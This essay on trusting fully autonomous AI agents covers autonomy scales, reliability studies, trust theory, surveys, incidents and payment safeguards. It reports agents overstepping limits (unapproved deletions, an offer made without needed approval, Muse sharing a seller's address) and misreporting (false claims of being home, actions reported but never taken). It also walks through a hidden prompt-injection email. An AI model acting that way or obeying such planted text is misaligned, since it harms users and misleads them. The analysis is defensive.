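# Fully autonomous AI agents in everyday life and what it would take to trust them

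## What a fully autonomous agent is, and what trusting one means

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox, a payment account or a folder of files, to work toward a goal in steps. It is fully autonomous when it acts without a person approving its individual actions, within any limits set beforehand. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and companies sell them for organising meetings, shopping online and dealing with customers. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Delegation means giving the agent a task and some authority to decide how to do it. People have always delegated to other people and have rough ideas about when that is sensible. Whether those ideas apply to software depends a good deal on how agents work and how they fail.

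### From answering to acting

Suppose a dishwasher stops draining, and its owner tells an agent to get it repaired this week for no more than $150. The agent's model makes a rough plan to check the warranty, find a repairer and arrange a time. It then makes a tool call, which is a structured request to another piece of software, to search the owner's mailbox for the receipt. The search returns a receipt from fourteen months ago with a two-year warranty, and the model uses this result to choose the next step. Since the manufacturer has to pay, the agent skips the search for a local repairer, opens the manufacturer's booking page and finds openings on Tuesday and Thursday. The owner's calendar shows a conflict on Tuesday, so the agent books Thursday, reads the confirmation, adds the appointment to the calendar and stops.

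*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on refunds, booking changes and similar office work, defines this loop formally. At each turn, the agent has the conversation so far and the results of its earlier tool calls. It produces either a message to the user or another tool call, which specifies a tool and its inputs. The agent never observes the underlying records directly. If the manufacturer's page still shows a Thursday slot that someone else has just taken, the agent sees only what is on the page.

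A chatbot that only answers questions would have given advice about warranties and left the booking to the owner, who could have noticed a wrong date. An agent enters the wrong date directly into the form and bases its next step on that date.

### Who approves what

Researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy, which measure different things. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model controls what a program does. The lowest level is a simple processor, whose output has no effect on what the program does next. A router chooses between paths set by a programmer. At the next level, the model chooses a tool and the inputs for it. A multi-step agent, such as the dishwasher agent, also decides which step comes next and whether to continue. The highest level is a fully autonomous agent, which writes and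 runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build one because the risks to people increase with each level.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, instead names each of its five levels after the role that remains for the user. Its example is a research report, with the same model, tools and request at every level. The dishwasher example works equally well.

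| User's role | What happens with the dishwasher |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user finds the receipt and chooses the repairer; the agent helps with a search or a form on request |
| Collaborator | User and agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| Consultant | The agent runs the job and asks about preferences, such as a quick repair or a cheap one |
| Approver | The agent comes back only when it needs a password, or a yes before it books |
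| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the log or press an emergency off-switch |

Because only the role changes, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the designer's decision, separate from capability. They also separate it from agency, by which they mean the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unattended has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

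The same system can rank differently on the two scales. An agent that writes a small program to sort family photographs, but waits for permission to run it, is near the top of the first scale, while its user is still an approver on the second. An agent that pays household bills unsupervised, using a fixed set of functions, is only a multi-step agent on the first scale, but its user is an observer on the second. The second scale is usually more informative for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, and it applies to each action separately. For example, a household can let its agent book free repairs without asking but require approval before it spends money, which makes the agent fully autonomous in booking those repairs but not in paying for things.

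Removing the approval changes what a principal needs to know, even if the agent does the same work. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a patch to fix a failing software test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the patch has to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and the developer will notice if it does not. If the agent commits the same patch unreviewed, the consequences of failure become the main concern, because nobody will notice a subtle mistake until the software breaks in use.

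An agent that can carry out a task may also lack the authority to decide it. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a working day in a simulated organisation, on 100 technically easy tasks. In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. The best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, updated the listings and told the people who needed to know. In two runs out of three, it also offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed, although the contract in its files showed that it needed the manager's agreement. In one of those runs it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

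Across eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work but only 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness. Giving the models more room to reason cut failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%. The 54 professionals who did the same workdays also showed imperfect restraint. The average agent did no better than they did on discretion, but outscored them on everything else. At least one of four models had failed each task while the tasks were being developed, so the figures probably overstate how often agents overstep in ordinary office work. The results still suggest that an agent's skill at a job is weak evidence that it will stay within its authority.

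### Long tasks

The dishwasher task took fewer than ten steps. Arranging a house move might take fifty or more, and the more steps a task has, the more chances an agent has to make a mistake. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p* to the power *t*. At 99% per step, that is about 60% over fifty steps and 37% over a hundred.

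*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*. The number of steps is ln(*s*) divided by ln(*p*), where *p* is the chance of getting each step right. An agent that is right 99% of the time per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance at about 693. An improvement that would hardly show on a test of single steps therefore makes tasks ten times as long possible. Higher odds of success require much shorter tasks. For a 90% chance, the limit is about ten steps for the first agent and 105 for the second.

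This assumes, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, that accuracy stays constant from step to step and that a single error makes the whole task fail. Real agents depart from both assumptions. To test the first, they gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as words came up, so that planning and outside knowledge could not affect the results. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, suggesting that earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this second effect, and all the models in that experiment are now old.

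The second assumption is too pessimistic, because agents can notice errors and repair them. If a booking page returns an error message, the agent can try again or phone instead. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) deliberately made some tool calls time out or return faulty responses, and most models performed only slightly worse. Yet many of the same models did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instruction.

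However, an agent can repair a mistake only if it notices the mistake and the step is reversible. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly, after valid tool calls that had changed the records in the wrong way. A refund to the wrong customer, for example, produces the same confirmation as a refund to the right one. Other steps, such as the offer of airtime, can't be reversed. The 60% is better read as a warning about long chains of unchecked steps than as a forecast for any particular agent.

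### Success on average and success every time

Someone who delegates the same job to an agent every week cares about how consistently it succeeds as well as its average performance. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the test required a correct answer on all four tries at each of the four variants, sixteen in all, their average fell to 85.8%. The stricter rule also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every try had to succeed.

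Those questions don't represent daily life, because Kelly and colleagues kept only ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The models answered in one turn, without tools. Individual people working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the basic versions right, but nobody tested whether they would get them right sixteen times.

The gap is wider for agents with tools. Li and colleagues ran 507 business tasks twenty times each. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model they tested, succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all twenty. If every attempt had had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed fewer than one task in a thousand all twenty times. Its failures must therefore cluster in particular tasks, and a principal could learn which tasks it does dependably. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11%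 every time, so for most tasks one success is little evidence that the next attempt will succeed. In CoworkerBench, the best agent solved 68.2% of tasks on one run, 84.0% at least once in three runs, and 50.0% on all three.

Rabanser and colleagues want to measure this property directly, along with others that an average hides. They borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

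- consistency, or whether repeated runs give the same outcome;
- robustness, or whether performance survives small changes in wording or conditions;
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, which they define narrowly as how often an agent breaks its constraints and how bad the consequences are.

To measure consistency of outcome, they compute (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the agent's success rate on that task, and average over tasks. An agent scores 0 on a task if it succeeds half the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Certain failure counts as consistent because a principal can plan around it. Over 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose quickly while overall reliability improved only a little. Stronger models have appeared since, so the size of the lag may have changed, but the paper's practical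 conclusion doesn't depend on it. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably the rest of the time may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable where nobody does.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Engineers were studying trust in machines long before language models existed. The standard account, Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), defines trust as a person's expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust in this sense is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour that may follow from it. An operator may trust a system but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

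Trust can be too high or too low. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene while a faulty navigation system took the ship off course and aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controls that would have helped them. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It also needs to be specific to each function rather than cover the machine as a whole.

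People find it hard to judge an AI separately on each task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants work with one simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy was fixed at a different level for each task, but participants carried their opinion of it from one task into the next. Those who rated its accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the rate the evidence warranted. So if an agent tidies a mailbox well, people are likely to give it undeserved credit for handling money.

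Trustworthiness, unlike trust, consists of the properties that justify relying on something, whether or not anyone does. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that deceivers can attract trust and trustworthy people can fail to get it. Having many satisfied users shows that people trust a product, but does not by itself make the product trustworthy.

Many philosophers hold that trust between people involves more than expecting good performance. Annette Baier, quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), calls it reliance on another person's "good will toward one", as distinct from their dependable habits. In Russell Hardin's version, given in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), the people I trust "deliberately take my interests into account because they are mine". On either account, a person can depend on a neighbour's punctuality without trusting the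 neighbour.

Ryan builds on this to argue that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. A user can have confidence in a system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. But the system feels no good will and cannot bear responsibility, so it can disappoint its user but not betray them. The user can only predict how it will perform, which Ryan calls reliance. He also argues that calling the software trustworthy draws attention away from the people who make and deploy it. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) raises a related doubt about what "trusting" an AI system could mean beyond relying on it.

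The case for speaking of trust in machines is partly empirical. Lee and See point out that people respond to machines socially, and that trust, measured as an attitude, helps predict when people will use automation, especially when it is too complex to understand fully. Ryan reports that Mark Coeckelbergh speaks of "quasi trust" in machines that appear to us as something like social partners. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also uses the word "trust" for AI assistants, because people ordinarily do and because it seems to fit in some cases, but it grants that the stricter view draws attention to moral considerations that still matter. Mariarosaria Taddeo gives the least demanding definition, for trust between artificial agents, in which one agent trusts another if the other's past success rate exceeds a threshold. Giubilini, who quotes this definition, wonders whether it still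 describes trust.

Much of this dispute is about the word "trust", and people who speak of trusting software need not claim that it has good will. Ryan's stronger point is that the looser usage can hide whose purposes an agent serves, since a success rate doesn't measure that. An agent has a maker, and often a separate seller, who have motives and can bear responsibility, so Baier's and Hardin's conditions for trust apply to them literally. As a working definition that leaves the dispute open, trusting an agent means relying on it while exposed to loss if it fails or serves someone else.

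### Four questions for any agent

Trusting an agent with a task depends partly on whether it is competent at that task. A demonstration shows that the agent can succeed, and an average shows how often it does. If the agent will act unsupervised, the evidence should come from repeated runs of the same job and should include how the agent behaves near the limits of what it is allowed to do.

Trust also depends on whose interests the agent serves. The dishwasher agent might steer every out-of-warranty repair to a firm that pays the agent's maker a commission. It would still pass a test of competence, because the dishwasher would run again and the bill would stay under $150.

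Trust in an agent depends partly on whether its actions can be undone. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that evaluators of systems that act on the outside world must look at recoverability and governability as well as performance. It also says that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. The owner can delete a mistaken calendar entry in a second. Cancelling a repair visit may cost a fee, and no one can take back a message that gave a stranger the front door code.

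If the agent books the wrong service and the $150 is gone, the owner bears the loss unless the repair firm, the agent's maker or an insurer has to cover it. The owner needs recourse, meaning a practical way to get an explanation, a reversal or compensation. Before delegating, the owner also needs to know which of those parties would provide it.

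## A personal assistant with access to mail, files and accounts

An agent arranging a dishwasher repair has to read mail, check a calendar and fill in a form. Several products now do this and much more, because their users connect them to mailboxes, messaging apps, files and payment accounts and leave them running. Each new connection makes the assistant more useful but also increases the damage a single mistake can do.

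### What assistants do unattended

Meta launched its assistant, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. It runs on a dedicated computer in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. The launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), says that Muse can negotiate for its user and do tasks such as sending email, booking travel, lowering a bill and selling a car. Muse also stores details that the user has mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions, and acts on them later.

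OpenAI's rival product is a line of "always on" helpers called dots, which people can connect to ChatGPT and to workplace platforms such as Slack, according to Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026). OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in late 2025, runs on the user's own machine. It can browse the web, read and write files, send messages by email or WhatsApp, and run commands on the operating system, according to Pochampally, An and Chen's *Assistant or Actor?* (2026).

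By default, Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users choose which services to connect and what Muse may do with each, such as only reading mail or also sending it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that a permission can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time. A separate program called Sentinel enforces these choices. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user.

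Sentinel first checks for an existing policy that authorises the action and notifies the user only if there is none, SiliconANGLE reports. A policy the user set once can therefore authorise many later actions. On Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, the user is an approver for actions that no policy covers and an observer for the rest.

Most of this description comes from the seller. Paul reported for Reuters that Meta launched Muse despite internal concerns that Muse mismanages its access to sensitive personal data. Meta's policies forbid the company to look inside users' cloud machines, but a Meta vice president acknowledged that it technically could. The company plans a version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds.

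### What people would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, which produced 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

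| Area of life | Average amount to hand over (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Apart from mental health, the areas have averages within half a point of each other, and the answers within each area vary widely. Overall, 15.0% of answers were for complete automation and 16.0% were for none. Personal finance has an average near the middle partly because people disagreed about it, with 17.0% wanting to hand over everything and 18.7% wanting to hand over nothing.

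Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would trust different parties with each task. An AI agent alone averaged 3.02, a human worker 3.41 and a team of the two 3.43. Respondents therefore trusted a human worker about equally with or without an AI, but trusted an AI working alone a good deal less.

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. After adjusting for the other factors, people who rated their trust one point higher wanted about half a point more automation. People were also more willing to delegate if they wanted the AI to take the lead, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They were less willing if they feared that automation would make life less fulfilling. Concern about privacy did not independently predict willingness, although it may have affected willingness through trust, which the model already included.

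Respondents described in their own words how an AI should do the task. They asked for help or collaboration in 66.2% of usable answers, for the AI to carry out the task in 48.0%, and for both in about a quarter. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. But respondents explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the answers. Either fewer people want that right than the conclusion suggests, or most who want it assume they would have it.

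The respondents were unusually comfortable with AI. About 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and 54% used language models at least daily. They were also judging hypothetical agents, which they had never seen make a mistake.

In a much larger survey of actual use, EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), 16% of 18,152 people across 23 countries and territories said they had used AI in the past six months that acted for them without human intervention. EY sells consulting services to the business leaders whom the report addresses, so it has a commercial interest in telling them that autonomy is spreading faster than they realise. The survey's examples also include automatic refills of shopping carts (11%) and rides in self-driving vehicles (9%), so the 16% does not measure how many people have an agent with access to their mail.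 Seven in ten respondents agreed that human oversight remains essential.

People don't necessarily act on such caution when they have an assistant. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, logged the behaviour of 73 students who worked through sixteen tasks in a web application for managing posts and user accounts. Two of the three groups could give tasks to an AI assistant. The researchers found no sign that these students avoided delegating riskier operations such as deletions. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the assistant, far more than differences between tasks. The students weren't deleting anything of their own, so they may well be more careful with a real mailbox. Still, some users may not hold back dangerous tasks, even when a product relies on them to do so.

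### What goes wrong in use

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit complaints from people who already delegate to AI agents. They collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight communities that discuss agents. They wanted to study agents' conduct, so they excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable of the task. They drew up a first list of categories from 120 posts that described a failure, then had a language model search larger samples for kinds of failure missing from the list until it found no more.

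The final list has 23 categories in seven groups. A language model applied it to the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human readers, the model's labels were right about 95% of the time, but it missed about a third of the failures.

| Group of failures | Reports | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 1,921 (29.0%) | Running on without progress (1,017) |
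| Following instructions and plans | 1,778 (26.8%) | Ignoring an explicit instruction (863) |
| Misreporting | 1,148 (17.3%) | Reporting actions it never took (679) |
| Limits of authority | 1,037 (15.7%) | Acting outside the task (498) |
| Manner toward the user | 449 (6.8%) | Claiming too much certainty (237) |
| Exposure of information | 163 (2.5%) | (a single category) |
| Passing a check but missing its purpose | 127 (1.9%) | (a single category) |

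The table counts complaints, mostly from technical communities, so it doesn't measure how often an assistant fails at household errands. Among failures of authority, 276 reports were about an agent that took a consequential step without asking, and 81 were about an agent that asked when it should have gone ahead. People may not bother to post about needless questions, but these counts are little evidence that users mainly want agents to interrupt them less.

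Mittal and colleagues then recruited 73 experienced users and had each read about five of the 23 kinds of failure. The failures these users had met most often differed from those that were most common on Reddit. Among those who rated each failure, 15 of 17 had seen an agent defer to them against the evidence, while only one of 14 had seen an agent expose private information. Across the categories, users expected the failures they judged more serious to be harder to notice. That is a problem for an assistant that works unattended, because its user may be the only person who could notice a failure.

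Participants who had lived through a failure considered it less serious than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. This may be partly because the researchers recruited people who use agents frequently, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad experience. Those who had experienced a failure most often responded by rewording the agent's instructions, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to think of restricting its permissions. Rewording is an unreliable remedy because agents sometimes ignore explicit instructions, which was the second most common complaint on Reddit.

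Pochampally and colleagues observed a more specific kind of dissatisfaction among 20 computer science undergraduates who had little experience with agents. The researchers gave them OpenClaw, invented documents and a test email account. The students used OpenClaw to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions.

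Trust averaged 3.10 for the email task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. The wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and 2.85 or less for the others. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students named this as a concern, though most considered the email itself adequate. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without approval.

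The task had been to draft *and send* the email, so the agent had done what it was told. One student acknowledged this but still wanted a guardrail before "final actions like sending the email". This supports the second interpretation of Wheeler and colleagues' 8.8%, that people assume there will be a final check without saying so. It also makes the high rank of communication in their survey harder to interpret, because that broad area includes both preparing a message and sending it in someone's name.

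High stakes alone don't explain the reaction. Submitting the wrong assignment could have hurt a student's grade, yet that task drew the weakest demand for approval, at 2.40. The agent only named a file, which the student could check before doing anything. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the email differed because it could not be recalled and another person would see it. Their study can't separate the effects of these two properties, and the email also received the lowest rating for success, so its quality may explain part of the lost trust. The students' general opinion of an agent may carry over from task to task, as Biswas and colleagues found, but their wish for control depended heavily on the action.

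### A deleted inbox and a keyboard for sale

Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email in early 2026 and described the result on X. Accounts differ on what the agent deleted. In the best-known version, it deleted mail from her inbox although she had told it to check with her before acting. Axios reports that it deleted files from her Mac. In either case, she had given the agent access, and it used that access for a deletion she did not want.

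How much the owner can recover from such a loss depends on how the agent deleted the data. Mail services usually keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a few weeks, so the owner can restore them if she notices in time. If the agent erases a file with a command that bypasses the trash, she can recover it only from a backup.

An instruction to check first is part of the model's input, and the model may fail to follow it. Permissions differ because software outside the model enforces them. If the mail account had allowed the agent only to read and label messages, the agent could not have deleted any, whatever the model did.

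The second incident involved Muse, and its permissions were part of the problem. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let it handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays the Guardian's reconstruction. A buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was available, and Muse immediately said it was. It agreed on a price and sent him Robb's address. Several hours later, Usman arrived at the building with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there. Muse answered "yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and knew nothing of the sale. Usman left after 20 minutes. An hour later, Muse sent him an apology in Robb's name, saying that Robb had been tied up.

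Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but says he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers or to accept low offers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), a standing setting allowed Muse to answer Marketplace messages, and Robb had expected another request for approval before anyone visited. Sood reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

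If Sentinel treated the setting as a policy that authorised replies, it had no reason to consult Robb about any particular reply, which would explain why no request came. A permission to send messages equally covers "still available", a home address and a false statement about who is at home. Robb had thought of the address as something to give out at the right moment, but a general permission to reply doesn't specify when that is.

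Robb and Usman made amends, and the sale itself did neither of them much harm beyond a wasted evening. The disclosure could not be undone, however, because Usman now knew where Robb lived. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* adds that Robb later told Muse to stop sharing the address, but that it sent the address again when he tested it with friends. This detail rests on Robb's word, though it resembles the case of the deleted inbox, in which the user gave a verbal instruction and left the agent's access in place.

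The reports describe Muse giving out one seller's address, though some headlines referred to "users". Muse had about 3 million downloads by then, and one case can't show how common such disclosures are. Muse's own explanation doesn't settle what went wrong either. It wrote to Robb, "I never asked for consent", which is accurate, but language models also produce this kind of apology when someone complains. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes another user who asked his agent why it had put 72 eggs in his grocery order. The agent first said it had misread his list. When he pointed out that the list had no eggs on it, the agent said it had added them for no reason. A log of an agent's actions and the permissions behind them would be better evidence than its own explanation.

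### When outsiders write the instructions

Nobody meant harm in either incident, but an outsider can deliberately steer an agent through prompt injection. This means planting text in a web page, message or file so that the agent mistakes it for an instruction.

The attack works because a language model receives its user's request, its developer's rules and the contents of whatever it has just opened as one long text. Developers train models to give priority to the user and to treat opened content as material to work on, but the model has to interpret which is which and can get it wrong. An ordinary mail program doesn't have this problem because it displays a message without acting on its contents.

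Suppose the dishwasher agent is searching a mailbox for the receipt and opens a message from a stranger with "dishwasher warranty" in the subject line. Below a few lines of advertising, in white text on a white background, the sender instructs any assistant reading the message to forward the latest email from the bank to a certain address and then delete the evidence. The owner would never see this text. If the agent follows the instructions, the attacker needs no password, because the agent is already logged in. Anyone who knows the owner's email address can try this.

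Broad access makes a successful injection more harmful. For an injection to leak private information, the agent must read something an outsider wrote, have access to the information and be able to send it somewhere. An agent that reads strangers' mail but can't send anything out might give its owner a false summary, but it can't forward a letter from the bank. An agent that browses the web without access to the mailbox can't leak the owner's mail. A general-purpose assistant has all three abilities because it needs them to find a receipt, look up a repairer and write to the firm.

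Some of Muse's protections address part of this. Muse can use its owner's passwords without seeing them and pay with a card number that works only once, so an attacker who controls its text can't steal the credentials. The attacker could still try to misuse an account Muse is logged in to. Sentinel's separate check on outgoing actions is a stronger safeguard than the model's own judgment, but a broad standing policy weakens it. An outsider may also get sensitive information just by asking. In the keyboard sale, Muse sent the address when Usman asked for it, as any buyer would, but a burglar could have made the same request.

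### Permissions, drafts and undo periods

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do if it misunderstands a request, ignores an instruction or is attacked. The owner of the dishwasher could give an agent access for a week to search for receipts from one manufacturer, without letting it send or delete mail. Such limits are best set at the start, because withdrawing access later doesn't erase what the agent has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor quoted by Sataua, points out that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds. OpenAI lets users request deletion of personal information, but turning off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT does not by itself delete what an agent received earlier.

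Limiting an assistant's permissions takes effort and can make it less useful. Somebody has to foresee which permissions each errand needs, and an agent with too few will stop halfway. Pochampally and colleagues warn that if the settings become too complicated, users may allow everything or forbid everything. Permissions can also be too coarse, as Robb's were. A rule for his case would have had to cover the content of messages, for instance by holding back any reply that contains a home address. Software can check for a known address far more easily than for a false claim to be at home.

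A separate account limits the agent's access to mail, files and money all at once. The agent gets its own mailbox, a folder with copies of the files it needs and a card with a low limit, and the owner forwards relevant messages. A planted message can then expose only what is in that mailbox, and a mistaken deletion destroys only copies. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study leaned toward this arrangement, with an average agreement of 4.00 out of 5 that they would be comfortable using the agent only in a sandbox or low-risk setting. But an assistant that sees only forwarded messages will miss a bill its owner forgot to forward, and a separate address doesn't help much when the agent has to act in the owner's name, such as when selling on Marketplace.

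With drafts, the agent prepares an action and the owner completes it. Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews, more than asked for any other safeguard. A draft of the message to Usman would have shown Robb the price and the address before either left his account. Drafts work less well for long tasks, because the agent can't prepare steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. They also make the owner wait and read, and people who get too many requests begin to approve them without looking. Dizon and colleagues found that their assistant saved students clicks and scrolling but no time overall, so a few extra confirmations could use up much of what an assistant saves.

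An undo period lets the agent finish an action but keeps the result reversible for a while. Deleted mail stays in the trash, a file system keeps earlier versions, and a mail program holds a message before sending it. This takes almost none of the owner's attention when all goes well, so it suits frequent, low-value actions. It helps only if someone notices the mistake before the period ends. A thirty-second delay is useful to a person who regrets pressing "send", but not to someone whose agent sends the message while they are asleep. For unattended work, the period has to be longer than the time between the owner's checks of the log. A trash folder that keeps mail for a month is easily long enough. A reply giving the owner's address to a buyer who wants to come over this evening can't wait that long and can't be undone once he has read it, so any check has to happen before the agent sends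 it.

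## An agent that buys things, and who pays for its mistakes

A wrong purchase is easier to undo than a disclosed address, because a shop can take the goods back and a card issuer can reverse the charge. Someone still bears the cost, and whether that is the buyer, the shop, the bank or the company that runs the agent depends on how the buyer paid and what the agent had permission to do.

### Seventy-two eggs

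In November 2026, Matt Smith of the equity firm Rebellionaire gave his agent a photo of his shopping list, and it added 72 eggs to his groceries. Landymore reports that the agent later wrote that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs "in the cart you checked out". If so, the agent filled the cart but Smith placed the order himself. This detail comes from the agent, whose explanations were unreliable, but Smith, who corrected its claim about the list in the same exchange, did not correct this one.

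Smith approved this purchase, but his approval didn't stop the mistake. Eggs look normal in a grocery cart, so to catch them he would have had to compare the cart with his list line by line, which is much of the work he had delegated. A checkout page shows what the customer is about to buy, but not which items he asked for. A page that marked the eggs as not on his list would have given Smith a better chance of noticing them.

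He hadn't caught the error in the final check, and his approval left him responsible for it and weakened any complaint. He couldn't tell his card issuer that somebody else had made the charge, and the shop had delivered what he ordered. He could ask the shop for a refund as a favour, or complain to the agent's developer.

### How an agent pays

Without a special payment system, an agent pays as its owner would, by typing a card number into a form or using a shop account that is already logged in. The shop may not know that software placed the order, and it has no record of what the owner asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for creating that record. It relies on digital signatures, which are codes computed from a document with a secret key. Other people can check who signed, and the code stops matching if anyone changes the document.

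When the buyer is there to approve the purchase, it typically goes like this:

1. The buyer connects a shopping agent to a credential provider, the company that holds the card details, and proves their identity to it.
2. The agent searches for products and assembles a cart with a merchant.
3. The merchant signs the cart, which commits it to fulfilling that order.
4. The credential provider supplies a payment method as a reference or in encrypted form, so the agent never handles the card number.
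5. The buyer sees the final cart on a "trusted surface", a screen designed to obtain informed consent.
6. The buyer approves, for example with a fingerprint. This creates a signed Checkout Mandate, which lists the goods and goes to the merchant. A separate Payment Mandate can go to the card network and the card issuer.
7. The issuer approves or declines the payment. It may also see a signal that an agent was involved, and it can demand an extra check, such as a confirmation in the buyer's banking app.

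If the buyer will be absent, the agent first repeats back what it thinks it should buy. The buyer confirms this and signs a Checkout Mandate that lists conditions instead of a finished cart. For example, the mandate might let the agent buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The mandate stays "open" while the agent looks, and becomes "closed" when the agent finds a purchase that meets the conditions. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the conditions can require the buyer to return and confirm.

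Each party then holds evidence for a later dispute. The merchant can prove that the buyer signed for these goods, or for conditions that cover them. The buyer can prove what the merchant promised and what conditions applied. The issuer can point to the mandate behind the payment, and the credential provider has a receipt showing whether it went through. AP2 leaves it to the payment networks to settle who pays when something goes wrong, and its stated aim is to supply evidence they can use.

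### Limits and credentials from the card networks

The card networks have added their own requirements. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). These companies must verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user authorized, and keep records of each transaction. Visa is also building agent payment systems with spending limits and approval controls, according to the Utah broadcaster KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*.

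Like a mail permission, a spending limit works best when software outside the agent enforces it. A card network can issue a token that replaces the card number and works only for one agent. If the token has a $100 limit, the network or the card issuer declines a $400 order, regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

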